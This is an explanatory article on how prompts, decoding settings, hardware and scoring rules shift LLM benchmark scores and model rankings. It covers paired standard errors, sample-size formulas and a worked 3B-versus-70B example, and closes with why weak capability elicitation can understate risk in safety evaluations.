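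Unequal prompt tuning can change which model ranks first. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) studied six embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for tasks such as search. Any of the six could rank first if it got its best prompts and the others got their worst, even the model that came last with default prompts. Giving one model its best prompts while the others kept their defaults also changed the ranking. Developers make this second mistake when they tune a prompt for their own small model but run a larger rival with a default prompt.

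Choosing the highest-scoring prompt also overstates accuracy, because the top score is partly luck. Suppose ten prompts each have a true accuracy of 80%, and an evaluator tests them on 100 questions. Each score has a standard error of 4 points, so if the errors are independent, the best score will be about 6 points too high on average. NAAIMES therefore tells evaluators to tune on one set of questions and report results on another, and lists failure to do so among the most common and consequential mistakes. As a starting point, it suggests setting aside 2 to 5 questions for trying things by hand, then using 70–80% of the rest for tuning and 20–30% for the final test. On GSM8K's test set, that would leave fewer than 400 questions for the final test. Aali and colleagues avoided splitting the test set by tuning on GSM8K's separate training set.

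### Small reasoning models

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, measured how much settings matter for nine reasoning models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. They used AIME 2024, MATH-500 and the 40 problems of AMC 2023, another American contest. Their standard setup had a temperature of 0.8, a limit of 32,768 tokens and a top_p of 0.9, which means sampling only from the most probable tokens that together hold 90% of the probability. They then changed one thing at a time:

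| What changed | Effect on accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Random seed, 20 runs | Up to 15 points on AIME 2024, 13 on AMC 2023 |
| Temperature, from 0 to 1 | Up to 15 points |
| top_p, from 0 to 1 | Up to 8 points |
| Hardware, five computing clusters | On AIME 2024, up to 8 points for a 1.5B model and 6 for a 7B one |
| Output limit | Lower limits reduced accuracy, especially on problems that need long solutions |
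| Prompt format | A mathematics prompt inside the chat template worked best, and leaving out the template reduced accuracy |

Higher temperatures tended to raise accuracy but made it less stable. Hochlehnert and colleagues describe the seed effect as a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points, but those in their main results are all 9 points or less, so 15 is more likely the gap between the highest and lowest runs. Some of the hardware effect is probably chance too. If run-to-run noise has a standard deviation of 6 points, the highest and lowest of five ten-run averages will typically differ by about 4 points.

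On AIME 2024, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B scored 26.6% with both evaluation programs tested, while the 7-billion-parameter S1.1 scored 22.2% with one and 17.7% with the other. The smaller model's lead grew from 4.4 to 8.9 points, but over three runs of 30 problems, that increase is only four answers.

Hochlehnert and colleagues then retested models whose developers had reported gains from further training. They tuned temperature and top_p for each model and averaged ten runs on the small benchmarks. The table shows accuracy, with the standard deviation between runs, for the starting model and three models trained from it by reinforcement learning:

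| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Did the gain survive? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 22.3 ± 5.2 | Starting model |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9 ± 6.0 | 21.3 ± 4.2 | No |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 ± 4.3 | 27.0 ± 3.7 | Partly, mainly on AIME 2024 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 30.3 ± 4.3 | Yes |

The Open-RS models had been reported to gain 10 to 15 points. Training on reasoning written by stronger models produced more reliable gains. OpenThinker-7B scored 30.5% on AIME 2024 and 26.0% on AIME 2025, compared with 12.3% and 7.3% for the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B.

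The gap between sizes was also large under these tuned settings. The 7B version of R1-Distill-Qwen led the 1.5B by 23.6 points on AIME 2024 and 9.2 on MATH-500. The AIME gap is far larger than the noise left after averaging ten runs, but a single run of each model at a badly chosen temperature could have hidden much of it. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend tuning the decoding settings for each model, keeping them the same across tasks, and running small benchmarks at least ten times.

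Settings seem to matter less for some stronger models. Epoch AI, a research group, tested gpt-oss at high reasoning effort on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, using different prompts and temperatures. Average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. The differences weren't statistically significant, and scores varied about as much when Epoch AI kept the same implementation. A strong reasoning model works through a problem whether or not the prompt asks it to, so its score may depend little on the wording. But an effect of several points is still possible, because an accuracy of 77% on 198 questions has a standard error of 3 points.

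The company serving the model made more difference in Epoch AI's tests. Some providers returned errors or empty replies, and others cut replies off before they reached the advertised length limit.

### How many questions does a 3-point gap need?

If a model answers each of *n* questions once and gets a share *p* right, the standard error of its accuracy is

$$\mathrm{SE}(p)=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

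*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends comparing two models that answer the same questions by taking the difference in their scores on each question, $d_i$. The standard error of the gap between their average scores is then $\mathrm{sd}(d_i)/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of questions. Li and Ni's intervals use the same formula.

Suppose a larger and a smaller model answer the same 1,000 questions. Both are right on 700, only the larger on 100, only the smaller on 70, and neither on 130, so their accuracies are 80% and 77%. The paired standard error of the gap is 1.3 points, which gives a 95% interval from 0.5 to 5.5 points. Treating the two scores as independent gives a standard error of 1.8 points and an interval that includes zero. Pairing makes the gap easier to detect because the models mostly get the same questions wrong.

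To plan a test, the evaluator also has to allow for the randomness of sampled answers. With *K* answers per question from each model, Miller's formula for the number of questions needed to detect a gap of *δ* is

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2}{\delta^2}\left(\omega^2+\frac{\sigma_L^2+\sigma_S^2}{K}\right)$$

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real gap. The term $\omega^2$ is the variance, across questions, of the difference between the two models' chances of answering correctly. The terms $\sigma_L^2$ and $\sigma_S^2$ are the variances of a single answer's score on a given question, averaged across questions, for the larger and the smaller model.

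In Miller's example, the chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and have a correlation of 0.5 between the models. Each $\sigma^2$ is then 1/6 and $\omega^2$ is 1/12. For a 3-point gap, *δ* is 0.03:

| Runs per model | Questions needed | Answers per model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3,634 | 3,634 |
| 2 | 2,181 | 4,362 |
| 4 | 1,454 | 5,816 |
| 10 | 1,018 | 10,180 |
| Unlimited | 727 | Unlimited |

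Miller gives 969 questions where the last row has 727, because the paper uses 1/9 for $\omega^2$, which doesn't match its stated correlation.

Adding questions takes less computation than adding runs, but each benchmark has a fixed number of questions. GSM8K's 1,319 questions would be enough with five runs. GPQA Diamond's 198 are too few, because even with unlimited runs a comparison would reliably detect only gaps of 5.7 points or more. With the 30 problems of one AIME contest, the smallest reliably detectable gap is about 15 points.

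Real comparisons may need fewer questions. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured the noise for more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that with one answer per question, the standard error of a paired gap is usually close to the standard error of one model's accuracy. At that level of noise, a single run needs about 2,200 questions at an average accuracy of 50%, and about 1,400 at 80%. Wang also found that the randomness of answers usually adds more noise to a paired gap than the choice of questions does, so averaging several runs greatly reduces the noise. On HumanEval's 164 problems, pairing and averaging together cut the smallest significant gap from 11 points to between 2 and 4.

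Greedy decoding can't replace averaging over repeated runs. In Miller's example with true-or-false questions, greedy decoding triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4, and repeating the run can't reduce that variance. Miller therefore advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise.

A single run can also rank two models in the wrong order. *ReasonBENCH* (Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025) ran each model 30 times per task. On HotpotQA, o4-mini beat its nearest rival, Claude Haiku 4.5, in 88% of the runs, so comparing one run of each would rank them wrongly about one time in eight.

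### A small design for a 3B and a 70B model

Suppose an evaluator compares a 3B and a 70B model on grade-school mathematics, using both greedy decoding and sampling at each developer's recommended temperature. One prompt is bare, and the other asks for step-by-step working with the answer on the last line. The strict scoring rule requires the last line to contain only the number, while the lenient rule also accepts an answer given in a sentence.

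The two scoring rules can use the same replies, so each model needs only four sets of them. These results are invented:

| Decoding | Prompt | Scoring | 3B | 70B | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Greedy | Bare | Strict | 40% | 52% | 12 |
| Greedy | Bare | Lenient | 44% | 76% | 32 |
| Greedy | Reasoning | Strict | 74% | 92% | 18 |
| Greedy | Reasoning | Lenient | 76% | 93% | 17 |
| Sampled | Bare | Strict | 37% | 51% | 14 |
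| Sampled | Bare | Lenient | 41% | 75% | 34 |
| Sampled | Reasoning | Strict | 71% | 91% | 20 |
| Sampled | Reasoning | Lenient | 73% | 92% | 19 |

The larger model leads in every setting, by 12 to 34 points. The interaction formula from earlier separates the causes of this variation. With the bare prompt and greedy decoding, switching from lenient to strict scoring changes the gap by 12 − 32 = −20 points. With the reasoning prompt, the same switch changes it by only 18 − 17 = +1. The 70B model evidently puts its answers in sentences unless the prompt specifies a format. The evaluator should read some of the rejected replies and, if they confirm this, set aside the two gaps measured with a bare prompt and strict scoring.

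Under lenient scoring and greedy decoding, the gap between the models is 17 points with the reasoning prompt and 32 points with the bare one. In log odds, the gap is nearly the same with both prompts (1.43 and 1.39), so the 15-point difference comes from the percentage scale. The scoring method still affects the gap in log odds, which with the bare prompt is 0.49 under strict scoring and 1.39 under lenient scoring.

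The interaction with decoding is −2 points in all four combinations of prompt and scoring. To estimate its standard error, the evaluator computes the interaction for each question and divides the standard deviation of these values by $\sqrt{n}$. With 1,319 questions and a standard deviation of 0.7, the standard error is 1.9 points, so an interaction of −2 points in one such comparison is not distinguishable from zero.

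It is better to report the gap separately for each prompt, as Li and Ni's rule does, giving about 33 points for the bare prompt and 18 for the reasoning prompt. The average of all eight gaps, 20.8 points, does not correspond to any actual way of using the models. A claim about answering without any written reasoning would also need a forced baseline.

Readers can check a comparison like this only if the evaluator publishes the settings:

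| Part of the test | What to publish |
| --- | --- |
| Models | Exact versions, number format, and provider or hardware |
| Input | The full prompt, including the chat template and any solved examples |
| Decoding | Temperature, top_p, any repetition penalty, and reasoning mode |
| Length | Output limit, stop sequences, and the share of replies cut off, for each model |
| Scoring | The extraction code, and the share of replies with no readable answer, for each model |
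| Search | Every setting tried, and the questions used for tuning |
| Results | Scores for each question and run, with standard errors for the gaps and interactions |

NAAIMES also asks evaluators to keep complete logs and record the version of the evaluation code. Scores for each question let others compute paired standard errors, which they can't do from two averages. The scores also show how many answers switched between right and wrong. In one test in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026), about a third of the answers switched after prompt tuning, although the number of correct answers changed by only one.

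### Why weak settings matter in safety tests

Safety evaluators test whether a model could help someone cause serious harm. Weak settings can make a dangerous model look safe, so evaluators use capability elicitation, which means trying to bring out what a model can do with better prompts, tools, or several attempts and a way of choosing the best one. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* warns that without elicitation, evaluators may significantly underestimate what skilled or malicious users could get from a model.

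A score from weak settings is a lower bound on capability, unless lucky guesses, leaked answers or overly lenient scoring have raised it. If weak settings understate capability more at one size than at another, the scores can rank the models' risks in the wrong order. Suppose an institute looks more closely at any model that scores above 60% on a test of dangerous knowledge. Under a weak setting, a small model scores 58% and a large one 45%. With good elicitation, they would score 62% and 85%. If the institute relied on the weak scores, it would look more closely at neither model, and the small one would seem more dangerous.

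The error can also lead evaluators to underestimate a small model. With HELM's standard prompt, Qwen3 4B scored 24 points below its best MMLU-Pro result, while Llama 3.3 70B scored 4 points below its own. If the questions had measured dangerous knowledge, the standard prompt would have made the small model seem much less capable than the large one, when the two were about equal. This matters for open-weight models because many more people have the hardware to run a 4B model than a 70B one.

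Giving every model the same search budget is a fair way to rank them, but a decision about risk depends on what an attacker could achieve. AISI notes that malicious actors differ in technical skill, expert knowledge and computing resources, and uses elicitation experiments to judge what each type of actor could do with a model. Evaluators can follow this approach by testing every model at several levels of effort, such as a plain question, a tuned prompt, and a tuned prompt with tools.

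AISI cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. Training a 70B model takes about 23 times as much compute as training a 3B model on the same text. A well-elicited small model could therefore score nearly as high as a much larger one tested with weak settings.
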